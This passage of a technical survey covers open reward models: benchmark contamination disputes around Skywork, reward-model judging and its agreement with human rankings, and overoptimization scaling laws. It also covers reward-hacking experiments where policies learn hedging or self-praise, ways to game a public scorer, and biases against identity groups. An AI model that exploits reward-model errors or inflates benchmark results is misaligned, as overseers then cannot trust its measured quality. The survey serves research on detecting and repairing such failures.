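Neither Amazon nor Skywork compared its result with one from a reward model trained by the same recipe on the policy's own base model. Their experiments show that a reward model can work with a policy from a different lineage, but not whether a matched reward model would have worked better. A developer who has only a mismatched reward model could run a short trial and track scores on skill tests as well as chat scores.

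### The overlap in Skywork's first dataset

A benchmark is even less useful if its test items are in the training data. Skywork published its first preference dataset in September 2024, when its reward models led the original RewardBench. Lambert reported in *MagPie RewardBench Contamination* that some of the dataset's prompts matched prompts in the benchmark.

The overlap came from a public dataset called magpie-ultra. Llama 3.1 405B wrote its prompts using Magpie, a method in which a chat model receives an empty template and writes the user's request itself, so the prompts should have been new. Lambert suspected that Meta had trained the model on some of the benchmark's prompts and that the model had reproduced them. If so, the overlap reached Skywork's data without anyone at Skywork copying the test.

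Skywork removed the 4,957 overlapping pairs, about 6% of the dataset, and trained new versions of its models. Their RewardBench scores did not fall. In Liu and colleagues' tests, the 8B Llama model's score rose from 92.5 to 93.1 and the 27B Gemma model's from 93.8 to 94.3. The overlap evidently contributed little to the models' top rankings, perhaps because the pairs shared the benchmark's prompts but not its responses.

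### Wang's test of Skywork-Reward-V2

In July 2025, shortly after Skywork-Reward-V2 was released, Zhilin Wang (2025) raised a more serious suspicion about its results in *Open-Data Reward Model Evaluations are Dead*. Wang, the lead author of HelpSteer3-Preference, is an expert on reward models but also builds competing ones at NVIDIA.

Wang had doubts about Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B-40M, the experimental version whose training data included reversed pairs. It had beaten every other reward model on all seven benchmarks that Skywork used, although results on some of them hardly correlate. Skywork had not released the data, and the first version of the paper included no training runs to show that the models were useful.

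Wang also found it odd that a reward model built on Llama 3.1 outscored one built on the newer Qwen3 and trained on the same data. The post gives the gaps as 13.4 and 10 points on two benchmarks, but those figures compare Qwen3 with the 40M model, which had extra data. With the main 8B Llama model, the gaps are 10.2 and 6.6. Liu and colleagues later reported that a Gemma 2 9B model trained on the V2 data averaged 82.8, close to Llama's 85.8 and above Qwen3's 79.3, so the high scores are not limited to Llama.

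For a direct test, Wang used JudgeBench, which contains pairs of responses to difficult questions in which one response is correct and the other is not. According to *Diffusion Reward Models* (2026), GPT-4o wrote 350 of the pairs and Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote 270. Its knowledge questions end with an instruction to repeat the letter of the chosen answer five times, such as "KKKKK". The instruction makes answers easier for a program to find but has nothing to do with whether they are right. Wang deleted it from 154 questions, deleted the repeated letters from the responses, and scored five Skywork models again:

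| Skywork model | Original accuracy | After the deletion | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| V2, Llama 3.1 8B, 40M | 80.5 | 66.9 | 13.6 |
| V2, Llama 3.1 8B | 74.7 | 70.1 | 4.6 |
| V2, Qwen3 8B | 69.5 | 63.6 | 5.9 |
| v0.1, Llama 3.1 8B | 58.5 | 53.0 | 5.5 |
| v0.2, Llama 3.1 8B | 59.7 | 53.9 | 5.8 |

The first two rows give the most informative comparison, because the 40M model differs from the main 8B model mostly in its extra reversed pairs. The 40M model began 9 questions ahead and finished 5 behind. Any help it got from those pairs on these questions depended on the irrelevant instruction.

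The sample is small, however. The 40M model had a net loss of 21 questions and the main model had a net loss of 7. Wang published only these net changes, but the reliability of the comparison depends on how many questions moved in each direction. If every change was a loss, the difference of 14 is about 2.6 standard errors, which would rarely happen by chance. If each model also gained ten questions, the difference is about 1.7 standard errors, which is much weaker evidence. Wang also chose this model because its results looked suspicious, and tested only one kind of edit.

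Even if the extra drop is real, it could have come from training the 40M model on JudgeBench items or on other public prompts with the same instruction. Wang concludes only that contamination is possible. The other models' drop of about 5 points could mean that they had all learned the format to some extent, or that a response is harder to judge without a clear statement of its final answer. The main 8B model, which other developers have used for training and filtering, dropped the least of the five.

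### Closed data and the proposed remedies

Wang's broader complaint is about incentives. A developer who releases training data lets others search it for test items, while one who releases only weights can train on test items with little risk. If users choose by benchmark score alone, they favor the developers who are hardest to check. Wang compares this to George Akerlof's 1970 "market for lemons" analysis of used cars. When buyers can't tell good cars from bad ones, they won't pay extra for quality, and sellers of good cars leave the market. Developers of fully open reward models might likewise stop making them.

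Wang proposes three remedies. Leaderboards could label each reward model as open-source, open-weight or closed. This would take almost no effort and would show users which results outsiders can check, but it would not detect contamination. Benchmark developers could also keep their test items secret. Open weights make this practical because the benchmark's operator can download a reward model and run the test privately, though users then have to trust the operator. The most relevant test would be to train a standard policy against every reward model. Wang calls this "very resource-intense", which is fair given that each run takes 768 processor-hours. The lineage results also suggest that using a single standard policy would favor reward models that happen to suit it.

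RewardBench 2 does not solve the problem permanently. Ai2 published the benchmark's prompts and responses under an open license, so any reward model trained since June 2025 could have learned from them. Skywork released the V2 models a month after the benchmark appeared, so contamination is a less likely explanation for their scores than for most other models' scores. The main 8B model made about a third fewer errors than INF-ORM on RewardBench 2, which suggests that much of its improvement was real. On RM-Bench, which had been public since 2024, it made about 70% fewer errors than INF-ORM. The larger improvement is consistent with contamination but does not prove it, since some benchmarks are easier to improve on.

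The revised Skywork paper answers some of the criticism. Liu and colleagues had originally removed training pairs whose prompts shared any 13 consecutive words with a benchmark prompt. They later searched both prompts and responses for shared sequences of 5 to 13 words, had a language model discard coincidental matches, and found no further contamination. Such a search can still miss a paraphrased question. When Chang and colleagues checked Amazon's training data for competition mathematics problems, they found 26 contaminated pairs through an exhaustive search for shared eight-word phrases, and another 42 by comparing the meaning of the texts and reviewing the candidates by hand.

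The paper's appendix also contains the downstream training runs that Wang had asked for. Policies trained with the V2 models were better than those trained with Skywork's older ones, as the table of policies above shows. The main 8B model matched a private set of human preferences 81.2% of the time, compared with 74.3% for GPT-4o. These results make it unlikely that V2's high scores came from memorized test items alone. Bhaskar and colleagues also independently found V2 better than v0.2 for chat.

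But Liu and colleagues did not include the 40M model in either experiment, so there is still no published evidence of this kind for the model that Wang flagged. They also took the training prompts from their own preference data, on which the V2 models should be most reliable, and compared V2 only with other Skywork models. Usefulness in training also does not rule out an inflated benchmark score.

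### Scores in 2026

The V2 models remained near the top a year after their release. The table combines scores from Liu and colleagues with a June 2026 comparison in *Skill-RM* (2026):

| Model | Type | RewardBench 2 | RM-Bench | JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2, Llama 3.1 8B, 40M | Scalar | 86.5 | 96.0 | 83.4 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2, Llama 3.1 8B | Scalar | 84.1 | 92.8 | 80.0 |
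| Auto-Rubric, Qwen3 32B | Generative, with written criteria | 82.3 | 88.1 | 80.9 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2, Qwen3 8B | Scalar | 78.2 | 82.6 | 73.4 |
| INF-ORM, Llama 3.1 70B | Scalar | 76.5 | 75.4 | 70.2 |
| RM-R1, DeepSeek-distilled Qwen 32B | Generative | 71.0 | 83.9 | 56.1 |
| RationaleRM, Qwen3 30B | Generative | — | 87.1 | 82.0 |

Newer systems have scored higher on two of these benchmarks. Wizwand's *Reward Modeling*, an online collection of published results, lists 93.3 on JudgeBench for a system called OpenRS and 92.1 on RewardBench 2 for an unnamed model. It still ranks the 40M model first on the original RewardBench, RM-Bench and two other benchmarks. The collection is incomplete, since its best score for precise instruction following is 57.5, below the 67.8 that Liu and colleagues report for the 40M model. Researchers continue to cite the 40M model's results. For example, *Patterning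 in Practice* (September 2026) reproduced Skywork's RM-Bench table, in which the top score is 96.0.

Scores that different papers report for the same benchmark are not always comparable. *Beyond Rubrics* (2026) leaves out RewardBench 2's Ties domain and uses 500 of the remaining 1,763 items to develop its method. The averaging method can also change how models rank. Liu and colleagues weighted JudgeBench's four subjects equally, and the 40M model scored 83.4, below the 86.2 of OpenAI's o3-mini at its high reasoning setting. Wang weighted every question equally, following the benchmark's official rule, and the 40M model scored higher, 82 to 80.9.

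Suspicions of contamination now extend to general models used as judges. *D&A* (2026), a November study of reward models for robots, tested a method that has a vision-language model describe a robot's behavior before assessing it. The method improved recent models' scores on two benchmarks, but it did not improve the score of Google's Gemini 4 Argon on one of them, RBM-EVAL-OOD. The researchers suspect that Google trained the model on that benchmark's data. The evidence is indirect, because the result could also occur if Gemini 4 Argon already judged those robots about as well as the method allows.

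## Judging other models with a reward model, and what happens when the score is gamed

Besides comparing reward models with one another, researchers use them to compare other language models. They give every language model the same prompts, collect one response to each, and have the reward model score them all. The win rate of model A against model B is the share of prompts on which A's response scores higher, leaving out ties:

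$$W(A,B) = \frac{\#\{x : r(x,y_A) > r(x,y_B)\}}{\#\{x : r(x,y_A) \neq r(x,y_B)\}}$$

If A scores higher on 310 of 500 prompts, B on 180, and the two tie on 10, A's win rate is 310/490, or 63%. Open weights let another researcher repeat the comparison years later with the same judge, whereas a company can change or withdraw a chat model it offers only online.

### Agreement with human rankings

Gera, Boni and colleagues (2025), in *JuStRank*, tested how closely such rankings match human ones. They took 63 language models' responses to the 500 prompts of Arena-Hard and scored them with eight open reward models and ten chat models. They then compared each ranking with the one that human votes had produced on Chatbot Arena for similarly difficult prompts. Their measure, Kendall's τ, is the share of pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share that they put in opposite orders.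 The table shows seven of the ten best judges:

| Judge | Type | τ with the human ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct | Chat model | 0.83 |
| URM-LLaMa-3.1-8B | Reward model | 0.82 |
| GPT-4o | Chat model | 0.82 |
| Llama 3.1 405B Instruct | Chat model | 0.81 |
| ArmoRM-Llama3-8B-v0.1 | Reward model | 0.80 |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B-v0.2 | Reward model | 0.79 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | Chat model | 0.78 |

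A τ of 0.80 means that the two rankings agree on 90% of pairs. All seven judges agreed with people on 89% to 91.5% of pairs, so the 8B reward models did about as well as a chat model 50 times their size. But Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, which is not a reward model, did almost as well. The comparison slightly favors the chat models, because Gera and colleagues report each judge's best setting and tried more settings for chat models. They tried four ways of turning scores into a ranking for every judge, and for chat models they also tried four ways of asking the question.

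A judge that is accurate on individual pairs can still rank models incorrectly if most of its errors favor the same model. Even many errors can leave the ranking correct if they affect all models equally. Most judges in *JuStRank* overrated Athene-70B, often ranking it first. They underrated GPT-4-0613, which was 27th in the human ranking but had a median rank of 38 among the judges.

Rankings of a few models can be much less reliable. In *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking* (2026), five language models judged 4,000 comparisons among nine systems. The best judges ordered 2 of the 36 pairs of systems differently from human voters (τ = 0.889), and the worst ordered 15 differently (τ = 0.167). Two low-cost models agreed with people more closely than two larger Anthropic models did. None of the five was a dedicated reward model, but a researcher using a reward model to compare a handful of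 similar policies probably faces the same problem.

### Offsets, length and style

A reward model's scores have no shared zero across prompts, and their scale can vary as well. Viswanathan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Discretizing Reward Models*, represent the score as

$$r(x,y) = s_x\,u(x,y) + b_x + \eta(x,y)$$

Here *u* is the response's true quality, *s*ₓ and *b*ₓ are a scale and an offset that depend on the prompt, and η is the reward model's error. The offset can change the ranking of the language models only if they answer different prompts or some responses are missing. Otherwise, it adds the same amount to each model's average.

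The scale of the scores matters even when both models answer the same prompts. Suppose A beats B by 1 point on each of two prompts and loses by 5 on a third. A's win rate is 67%, but B's average score is 1 point higher. If the gap on the third prompt is wide only because scores for that prompt have a larger scale, the average gives it too much weight. Win rates avoid this problem but count a narrow win as much as a decisive one. The three reward models in the table did best with average scores, so win rates are not always the better choice.

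Neither method corrects the error term, which may systematically favor some styles. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling*, Duan, Rong and colleagues (2026) trained an ordinary Bradley–Terry reward model from Gemma 2B. They tested it on the hard part of RM-Bench, where the worse response is deliberately longer and better formatted. Its scores correlated with response length at 0.488, although a perfect judge would score the longer response in each pair lower. A ranking based on such a reward model would favor verbose systems.

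The problem is worse if the same reward model trains a policy and then grades it, because every error the policy has learned to exploit counts as an improvement. *Random Is Hard to Beat* (2026) lists three open reward models, including Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B, for both labeling training preferences and estimating win rates. It also uses judges from the GPT-5 family, which provide a check independent of the training labels.

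### Training on one reward model and judging with another

Human judgment is the best check on whether a trained policy has really improved, but it is expensive. LMArena's *A New Benchmark for Evaluating Reward Models and LLM Judges* trained a Llama 3.1 8B policy with each of several reward models and collected 12,190 human votes to compare the results. A stronger reward model can replace human judges at much lower cost.

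Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton established this experiment in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). They treated a 6B reward model, the "gold" model, as the true standard of quality. It labeled comparisons on which they trained smaller "proxy" reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimized a policy against each proxy, by best-of-N or by reinforcement learning, and measured both scores along the way. The proxy's score kept rising, while the gold score rose, peaked and fell. Two formulas fit the gold score closely:

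$$R_{\mathrm{BoN}}(d) = d\,(\alpha_{\mathrm{BoN}} - \beta_{\mathrm{BoN}}\, d), \qquad R_{\mathrm{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha_{\mathrm{RL}} - \beta_{\mathrm{RL}} \ln d), \qquad d = \sqrt{D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})}$$

*R* is the gain in gold score over the starting policy π_ref, and *d* is the square root of the KL divergence between the optimized policy π and π_ref. The coefficient α sets how fast quality improves at first, and β sets how strongly the proxy's errors reduce the gain as optimization continues. The coefficients differ between best-of-N and reinforcement learning, as the subscripts indicate, and also vary with the proxy.

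For best-of-N, the standard formula gives the divergence from N alone:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}} = \ln N - \frac{N-1}{N}$$

Suppose, purely for illustration, that α is 1 and β is 0.2. The gain is then *d* − 0.2*d*², which peaks where its slope, 1 − 0.4*d*, is zero. The peak is at *d* = 2.5, which corresponds to a KL divergence of 6.25, or about 1,400 samples.

| N | KL divergence | Gain in true quality |
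|---|---|---|
| 16 | 1.84 | 0.99 |
| 128 | 3.86 | 1.19 |
| About 1,400 | 6.25 | 1.25 |
| 10,000 | 8.21 | 1.22 |
| 1,000,000 | 12.82 | 1.02 |

Sixteen samples provide 79% of the maximum gain, and even a million do slightly better than sixteen. Taking too many samples does little harm because the divergence grows only with the logarithm of N. But the best N depends heavily on β. If β were 0.4, quality would peak at a divergence of 1.56, which takes only 12 samples. A developer who sees only the proxy's score cannot tell these cases apart.

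Reinforcement learning has no such built-in limit. Its quality curve peaks at *d* = *e*^(α/β − 1), and a long enough run can go far past that point. Divergences are not directly comparable between the two methods, though, since Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning used much more divergence for a similar gain.

A gold reward model is also an imperfect substitute for human judgment. The proxies learn its biases from its labels, so the experiment may understate how far a proxy departs from what people prefer.

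### What open models have added

Gao and colleagues found a clear pattern in how the curves depend on the proxy's size, but not in how they depend on the amount of training data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, studied the effect of the amount of data, using NVIDIA's open Llama-3.3-Nemotron-70B-Reward as the gold model. They trained Qwen3 proxies of 0.6B to 4B parameters on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. For each of 128 new prompts, they drew 8,192 responses and measured the gold score at many values of N.

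The highest gain in gold score closely followed *a* + *b*√(ln *M*), where *M* is the number of comparisons and *a* and *b* are constants. This formula explained 97% to 99% of the variation with clean labels and about 95% to 96% with noisy ones, even though a third of the noisy labels differed from the clean ones. For the smallest proxy, a fit using √*M* explained only 80% of the variation. A fit using ln *M* did almost as well as √(ln *M*), so the experiment is better evidence that the gain grows slowly than that either formula is right. Increasing *M* from 600 to 300,000 raises √(ln *M*) from 2.5 to 3.6, and doubling *M* from there would raise it by less than 3%.

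Aouad and colleagues also derived a limit from a simplified model in which the quality of possible responses has a normal distribution. No policy with a divergence of at most *K* can gain more than

$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \ln(1+2pM)\}}$$

where σ is the standard deviation of quality and *p* is the fraction of all possible responses that suit a given prompt. While *K* is the smaller term, more optimization can raise the limit. Once *K* exceeds the logarithm, only more data can. The divergence a developer allows should therefore grow with the logarithm of the number of comparisons. The experiments selected or reweighted stored responses, so they have not yet confirmed this rule for policies trained by reinforcement learning.

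Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, trained policies on creative writing. Their gold model was a Qwen3-32B fine-tuned on pairs of Reddit stories labeled by users' votes. They trained smaller Qwen3 judges to reproduce its choices, either by naming the better story immediately or by reasoning first. They then used each judge to train a policy through online DPO, in which the policy repeatedly writes two new responses and learns from the judge's choice between them.

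The reasoning judges were more accurate on stored stories at every size, but the judges that answered immediately produced the better policy in seven of eight matched comparisons. The gold model's ratings of the policies at their peaks differed by an average of 126 Elo points, equivalent to winning about 67% of direct comparisons. After their peaks, policies trained by reasoning judges lost an average of 130 points, compared with 60 for policies trained by the judges that answered immediately. In one 4B experiment, the policy trained by a reasoning judge reached 803 points and then fell to 501. When the same Qwen3 model served as the judge without any judge training, the policy finished at 542.

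With the 4B reasoning judge, the 4B policy peaked around step 320 and the 8B policy around step 130. Larger policies may find a judge's errors sooner. If so, a reward model that is safe for one policy might not be safe for a stronger one. However, Raychev and colleagues did not identify the cause and tested only one family of models.

The advantage of the immediate-answer judges is also uncertain. The gold model answers immediately too, so it may share their preferences. When Qwen3-235B compared a sample of the policies' stories, it chose those from the immediate-answer group in 42 of 80 cases, close to an even split. In one of these runs, 94% of the stories at the policy's peak began with the same line. The gold model rated this policy highly, but readers would quickly notice the repetition.

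### Searching a public scorer for errors

Anyone can search a published reward model for errors to exploit or fix. The simplest way to inflate a ranking is to sample many responses and submit the one that scores highest. Suppose two contestants use the same language model, and one submits its first response to each prompt while the other submits the highest-scoring of N. All N + 1 responses come from the same distribution, so the first contestant's response has a 1/(N + 1) chance of scoring highest. At N = 16, the second contestant wins 94% of the time.

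The organizer of a ranking can prevent this by generating the responses, but a contestant could still train a model against the scorer beforehand. Unlike contaminating a leaderboard, this does not require knowing the test prompts. Keeping the scorer secret would make both tactics harder, but outsiders could then no longer check the ranking.

Most documented gaming happens in training, where the policy finds the reward model's errors without anyone intending it. Bhaskar and colleagues' policies, for example, learned to praise their own answers. Viswanathan and colleagues produced a similar effect under controlled conditions by training a reward model on pairs of which 80% favored correctly following instructions and 20% favored hedged language. A policy trained on its scores at first answered a riddle with "a Casino possibly a nightclub or a bar". By step 112 it was inserting "possibly" throughout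 its answers, and its ability to follow instructions had declined. When only 10% of the pairs favored hedging, the decline was smaller but still present.

Researchers can look for weaknesses in a reward model before a policy exploits them. In *Reward Auditor*, Zang, Wei and colleagues (2026) apply ten kinds of changes to preference pairs, from typos in the prompt to changes in the style of the responses. They compute the Bradley–Terry probability of the preferred response before and after each change, then test whether the average drop is larger than chance would explain and large enough to matter. A fall from 0.9 to 0.6 counts as a warning, but an ordinary accuracy test would miss it because the reward model still makes the right choice.

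### Repairs and their measured effects

One fix addresses score differences between equally good responses. For example, a model asked to name a winner at Wimbledon in 2019 could correctly name any of several champions. Skywork's 2024 reward model gave Novak Djokovic a score of −1.3 but gave Robert Farah, who won the men's doubles, −19.3. That was slightly below the −18.8 it gave Jack Sock, who did not win a title that year.

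Viswanathan and colleagues reduce such differences by turning the scores into a few discrete levels. They run the reward model four times on each response, randomly switching off 2% of its internal units each time, and use the variation to estimate how uncertain the score is. An algorithm then groups responses whose scores are probably close together and gives every response in a group the same whole-number reward. Under GRPO, responses with equal rewards get equal advantages, so the policy can't exploit score differences within a group.

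On the Ties questions, the researchers measured how often each reward model scored a correct answer clearly above a wrong one, and how often it gave nearly equal scores to equally good answers:

| Reward model | Correct above wrong, before | After | Equal answers scored alike, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork, 2024 | 99.2% | 97.4% | 42.4% | 52.5% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2 | 98.1% | 96.0% | 45.2% | 50.4% |
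| GRM | 97.0% | 82.6% | 41.4% | 78.5% |
| ArmoRM | 93.3% | 85.4% | 35.4% | 56.0% |

The results refine Razin and colleagues' argument that a good reward model for training spreads its scores widely. A wide spread helps when it separates good responses from bad ones but does harm when it separates equally good ones. However, the repair lowered Skywork-Reward-V2's score on the benchmark's official Ties measure from 71.4 to 56.7, so a developer who relied on that score would reject the repair.

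The researchers then trained Llama 3.1 8B Instruct with the original and discrete scores. The discrete scores gave clearly better results in 10 of 24 comparisons, but training took about 15% longer. With ArmoRM and the stronger KL penalty, accuracy on the mathematics test MATH was 20.8 with the original scores and 45.1 with the discrete ones, though the policy had scored 47.2 before any training. The other 14 comparisons showed no clear difference, but one of them included a serious failure. With Skywork-Reward-V2 and the stronger penalty, average accuracy on MATH was 51.6 with the original scores and only 33.4 with the discrete ones, because in one of three runs the policy answered the example questions in its prompt instead of the real one. That run made the results so variable that the difference did not count as significant.

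Duan and colleagues instead change the reward model's final layer. Their Bayesian non-negative reward model calculates the score as

$$r(x,y) = \sum_k \theta_k(x,y)\,\Phi_k, \qquad \theta_k \ge 0,\ \Phi_k \ge 0$$

where θₖ measures how strongly a response shows feature *k* and Φₖ sets how much that feature counts in every score. Training treats both as uncertain quantities and pushes most of them toward zero. A feature such as elaborate formatting can therefore appear in a response without raising its score. This added only 1.3% to the training time of an 8B reward model.

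The change cut the correlation between length and score from 0.488 to 0.123, but overall accuracy on RM-Bench rose only from 57.3% to 60.4%. A best-of-N test used up to 405 samples, with an open Mistral-based reward model as the gold standard. As N grew, the ordinary reward model chose worse responses, while the repaired one stayed in line with the gold scores.

The repair's effect on trained policies is less clear. Duan and colleagues applied it to Skywork's 2024 reward model and trained two policies on the resulting scores. Each policy improved on five of eight standard tests and got worse on three. One fell from 72.5 to 60.7 on HellaSwag, a test of common sense. Two human experts compared 50 pairs of answers and preferred the trained Llama 3.1 policy in 51% of cases and the original in 31%. The original policy had not been trained on any reward model in this experiment, so Skywork's unrepaired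 scores might have produced much of the gain.

REFORM, a method from Pathmanathan and Huang's *Reward Models Can Improve Themselves* (2025), uses a reward model's own scores to find its errors. The scores steer a language model, as it writes, toward good responses that score too low and bad ones that score too high. The researchers add these examples to the training data and retrain the reward model. On Anthropic's HH-RLHF and PKU-Alignment's BeaverTails data, they report greater robustness with no loss of quality on ordinary responses. Because the search is guided by the reward model's scores, an attacker with the same weights could use it to find exploitable responses.

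Retraining is unlikely to remove every error. According to the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), repeatedly retraining a reward model on new human feedback slows over-optimization, but each round helps less than the one before. Retraining also helps only if users switch to the repaired version, and downloads of Skywork's v0.2 model remained high a year after V2 came out.

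## What open reward models value: the Oxford studies

A chatbot's answers give only indirect evidence of what its reward model favored, but researchers can read a downloaded reward model's scores directly. Christian and colleagues at the University of Oxford did so on a scale that would be expensive through a metered service. Testing ten reward models on one question took about 1.8 million scores. Later in their research, they used gradients from inside a reward model and trained new reward models from open base models, which access to scores alone would not have allowed.

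### Exhaustive token search

Their method, exhaustive token search, covers every token a model can read, including words, parts of words, emoji and fragments of code. Llama 3 has about 128,000 tokens and Gemma 2 about 256,000. The researchers give the reward model one prompt, have it score each token as a complete response, and sort the tokens by score. Their first prompt was "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" Because the search covers every token, it is certain to find the highest-scoring one-token response. The researchers also looked at the probabilities that finished chat models assign to each token, but this mostly turned up common openings such as "The" and "A".

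Two reward models from one developer, the GRM models built on Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B, produced very different lists. The Gemma-based model ranked variants of "love" near the top, along with "wonder", "hope" and "sonder" (the realization that every passer-by has a life as vivid as one's own). The Llama-based model ranked "freedom" first and also ranked "opportunity" and "discovery" highly. The bottom of the Gemma-based model's list was mostly slurs and words for violence, while the bottom of the Llama-based model's list was mostly code.

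In 2025, Christian and colleagues read the first list as a sign of training for harmlessness and the second as a sign of training for helpfulness. But in 2026 they noted that the developer had used the same preference data for both models, so different training goals are unlikely to explain the difference between the lists.

The researchers compared all ten models with people using data from EloEverything, a website where visitors choose which of two things they rank higher. Its 12,515 users had made 1.8 million comparisons among more than 7,000 things, people and concepts. On average, two reward models put 78% of pairs in the same order (τ = 0.55), while a reward model and the website's users agreed on 65% (τ = 0.29). The top-ranked item was "Unconditional love" for five models, "Sports bra" for one, and the book "Gödel, Escher, Bach" for ArmoRM.

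The website's users are not a representative sample, and they saw pictures that the models were not given. The disagreement among the models is harder to dismiss, since they all received the same prompt and nine of them ranked in the top 20 on RewardBench.

### High scores, low scores and wording

In all ten models, most tokens had low scores and a few scored far above the rest. This alone is weak evidence, because most tokens in a vocabulary make poor answers to any given question. A better test used words that experts had rated from −5 (very negative) to 5 (very positive). In eight of the ten models, the words' scores as answers for "the greatest thing ever" changed faster with the rating among positive words than among negative ones. The models' rankings also matched those of the website's users slightly better on the users' 100 favorite items (τ = 0.19) than on their 100 least favorite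 (τ = 0.08). Users ranked "The Holocaust" last, but most models ranked it substantially higher.

Christian and colleagues suspect that this asymmetry arises partly because developers ask annotators which response is better, never which is worse, but they did not test this. These reward models distinguish least among bad answers, where safety training needs fine distinctions and where a policy trained on reversed scores would have to operate.

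The pattern also depends on the question. When the researchers asked for the worst thing ever, negative words scored higher, and in five models the scores also distinguished more finely among them. The ranking for "worst" was not the reverse of the ranking for "best", because most tokens scored low on both questions and a few, including "depends" and "impossible", scored high on both.

Common words also tended to score higher than rare ones. After the researchers accounted for how positive each word was, this effect was significant in two of the ten models for "best", five for "greatest" and eight for "worst". The researchers suggest that the base model's tendency to predict common words influences the scores.

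### Low scores for identity groups

In the two GRM models, some words for Black people or gay people were among the lowest-scoring answers to "the greatest thing ever", alongside slurs, violent words and broken code. On the website's list, users ranked "Black people" about 200th, while its average rank across the models was 6,591st. The gap was nearly as large for sexual topics such as "Human sexual activity", which users ranked 45th, compared with 5,913th for the models.

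The reward model seems to penalize the mention of Jews, whatever the question. When the researchers searched for the lowest-scoring short answers, "Jews" appeared in the results for both the question about the greatest thing and the one about the worst thing. A low score therefore does not necessarily mean that the model rates the group as bad.

Christian and colleagues think this is a side effect of safety data, in which the names of minority groups appear often in rejected responses and rarely in ordinary ones. Hate-speech detectors have developed a similar fault for the same reason. The explanation is hard to confirm because the developers documented their training data poorly. A policy trained on such scores could learn to avoid mentioning these groups even when a good answer requires it.

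### Agency and communion

The 2025 paper left the role of the base model unclear. The base model explained about a quarter of the variation between the models' rankings, but very little once the researchers accounted for RewardBench rank. In January 2026, Christian and colleagues tested the base model's influence more directly.

The researchers used lists of words that psychologists associate with agency (individual goals, as in "success" and "freedom") or communion (relationships, as in "love" and "family"). They gave the same ten reward models 54 versions of the question. Half asked for the best thing and half for the worst, with variations such as "of all time" and "in a single word".

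The Llama-based models ranked agency words higher than the Gemma-based models did, and communion words lower. The differences reversed when the question asked for the worst thing, as expected if the scores reflect values and aren't just higher for certain words whatever the question. The effect size was 0.40 to 0.43, meaning that the two averages differed by that many standard deviations. If the ranks follow a normal distribution, a word from the favored group would outrank one from the other group only about 61% of the time, so the two families overlap heavily.

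The contrast was clearer among the highest-scoring answers, which matter most in training. On average, the Gemma-based models' top ten tokens included five communion words and no agency words. The Llama-based models averaged 3.7 communion words and 2.3 agency words, so even their top ten had more words about relationships than about individual goals.

A second word list, covering five moral concerns, gave less consistent results. When asked for the best thing, Llama-based models favored words for authority and fairness, while Gemma-based models favored words for care, loyalty and sanctity. The differences for authority, loyalty and sanctity did not reverse when the models were asked for the worst thing, so they may reflect a preference for the words more than for the values they name.

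### Tracing the difference to the base models

Christian and colleagues next examined Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B, two of the language models that developers had used to build the reward models. The probabilities these models assigned to agency and communion nouns showed the same split. The split appeared in both the chat and original pretrained versions, so it existed before any chat training.

The researchers also expressed the difference between the two chat models as a reward. The log-ratio that lets a DPO-trained model serve as a reward model works for any two language models, and here it gives the reward that would turn Gemma into Llama. However, the plain ratio exaggerates differences between tokens that neither model would write. If Gemma gives a junk token a probability of 10⁻¹² and Llama gives it 10⁻⁶, the log-ratio is 13.8. The mixture-weighted log-ratio (MWLR) corrects this by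 multiplying by the token's average probability:

$$\mathrm{MWLR} = \frac{p+q}{2}\,\big(\ln q - \ln p\big)$$

Here *p* is the token's probability under Gemma and *q* its probability under Llama. The junk token's score drops to 0.000007, while a word with probabilities of 0.1 and 0.6 scores 0.63. To check the measure, the researchers fine-tuned a copy of Gemma to answer with ten words about authority, such as "duty" and "obedience". When they compared the copy with the original, those ten words had the ten highest scores.

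In the comparison of Gemma with Llama, "Freedom" scored highest among 85,517 shared tokens, and "Love" was second from last, above only a formatting symbol. The researchers then compared each of three Gemma 2 chat models with each of seven Llama 3 chat models, ranging from 1 to 70 billion parameters. "Freedom" scored higher than "Love" in all 21 pairs, and the gap generally grew with model size. All these comparisons used one prompt, so they show a consistent difference over two words but don't give a full profile of either family's values.

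### How much preference data weakens the effect

Christian and colleagues tested whether training on the same human preferences would remove such differences. They built their own reward models from the two small chat models, using the same settings and data for both. The data were either Skywork's 77,000 pairs or between 13,000 and 106,000 pairs from the Unified Feedback collection. On Skywork's data, the gap between the Llama-based and Gemma-based models was widest at the start, narrowed over the first third of training, and then stopped narrowing. The source of the data made little difference, but the amount mattered, and overcoming the gap took roughly 100,000 pairs.

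This figure does not apply to all reward models. Those built on Qwen2.5 3B leaned toward communion even more than the Gemma-based ones, and training on 106,000 pairs did not close the gap between them and either of the other families. The GRM models still differed strikingly after more than 630,000 pairs, perhaps because their training is designed to preserve the base model's ability to generate text.

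However, the researchers trained their models with LoRA, which adjusts a small set of added weights and leaves the original network fixed. Training the whole network might erase more of the base model's influence. The researchers also did not test Skywork-Reward-V2, which was trained on 26 million preference pairs, about 250 times the amount that was enough for Llama and Gemma.

Evidence from trained policies also suggests that the base model has an influence. In *Cognitive models can reveal interpretable value trade-offs in language models*, Murthy, Zhao and colleagues (2025) trained Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B on two preference datasets with two algorithms. They tested the policies on socially awkward situations, such as telling someone what you think of their bad cake. They used a psychological model of polite speech to estimate, from the answers, the weight each policy gave to being informative,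 being kind and making a certain impression.

These weights changed most in the first quarter of training. The choice of dataset also changed them, but generally did not make the two base models converge. The exception was the impression a policy tried to give, which ended up similar in all the PPO runs. Qwen put more weight on being informative than Llama did, which fits poorly with the communion leaning of Qwen-based reward models. The two studies used different tests and model sizes, but the mismatch is a reason not to describe a base model's values with a single label.

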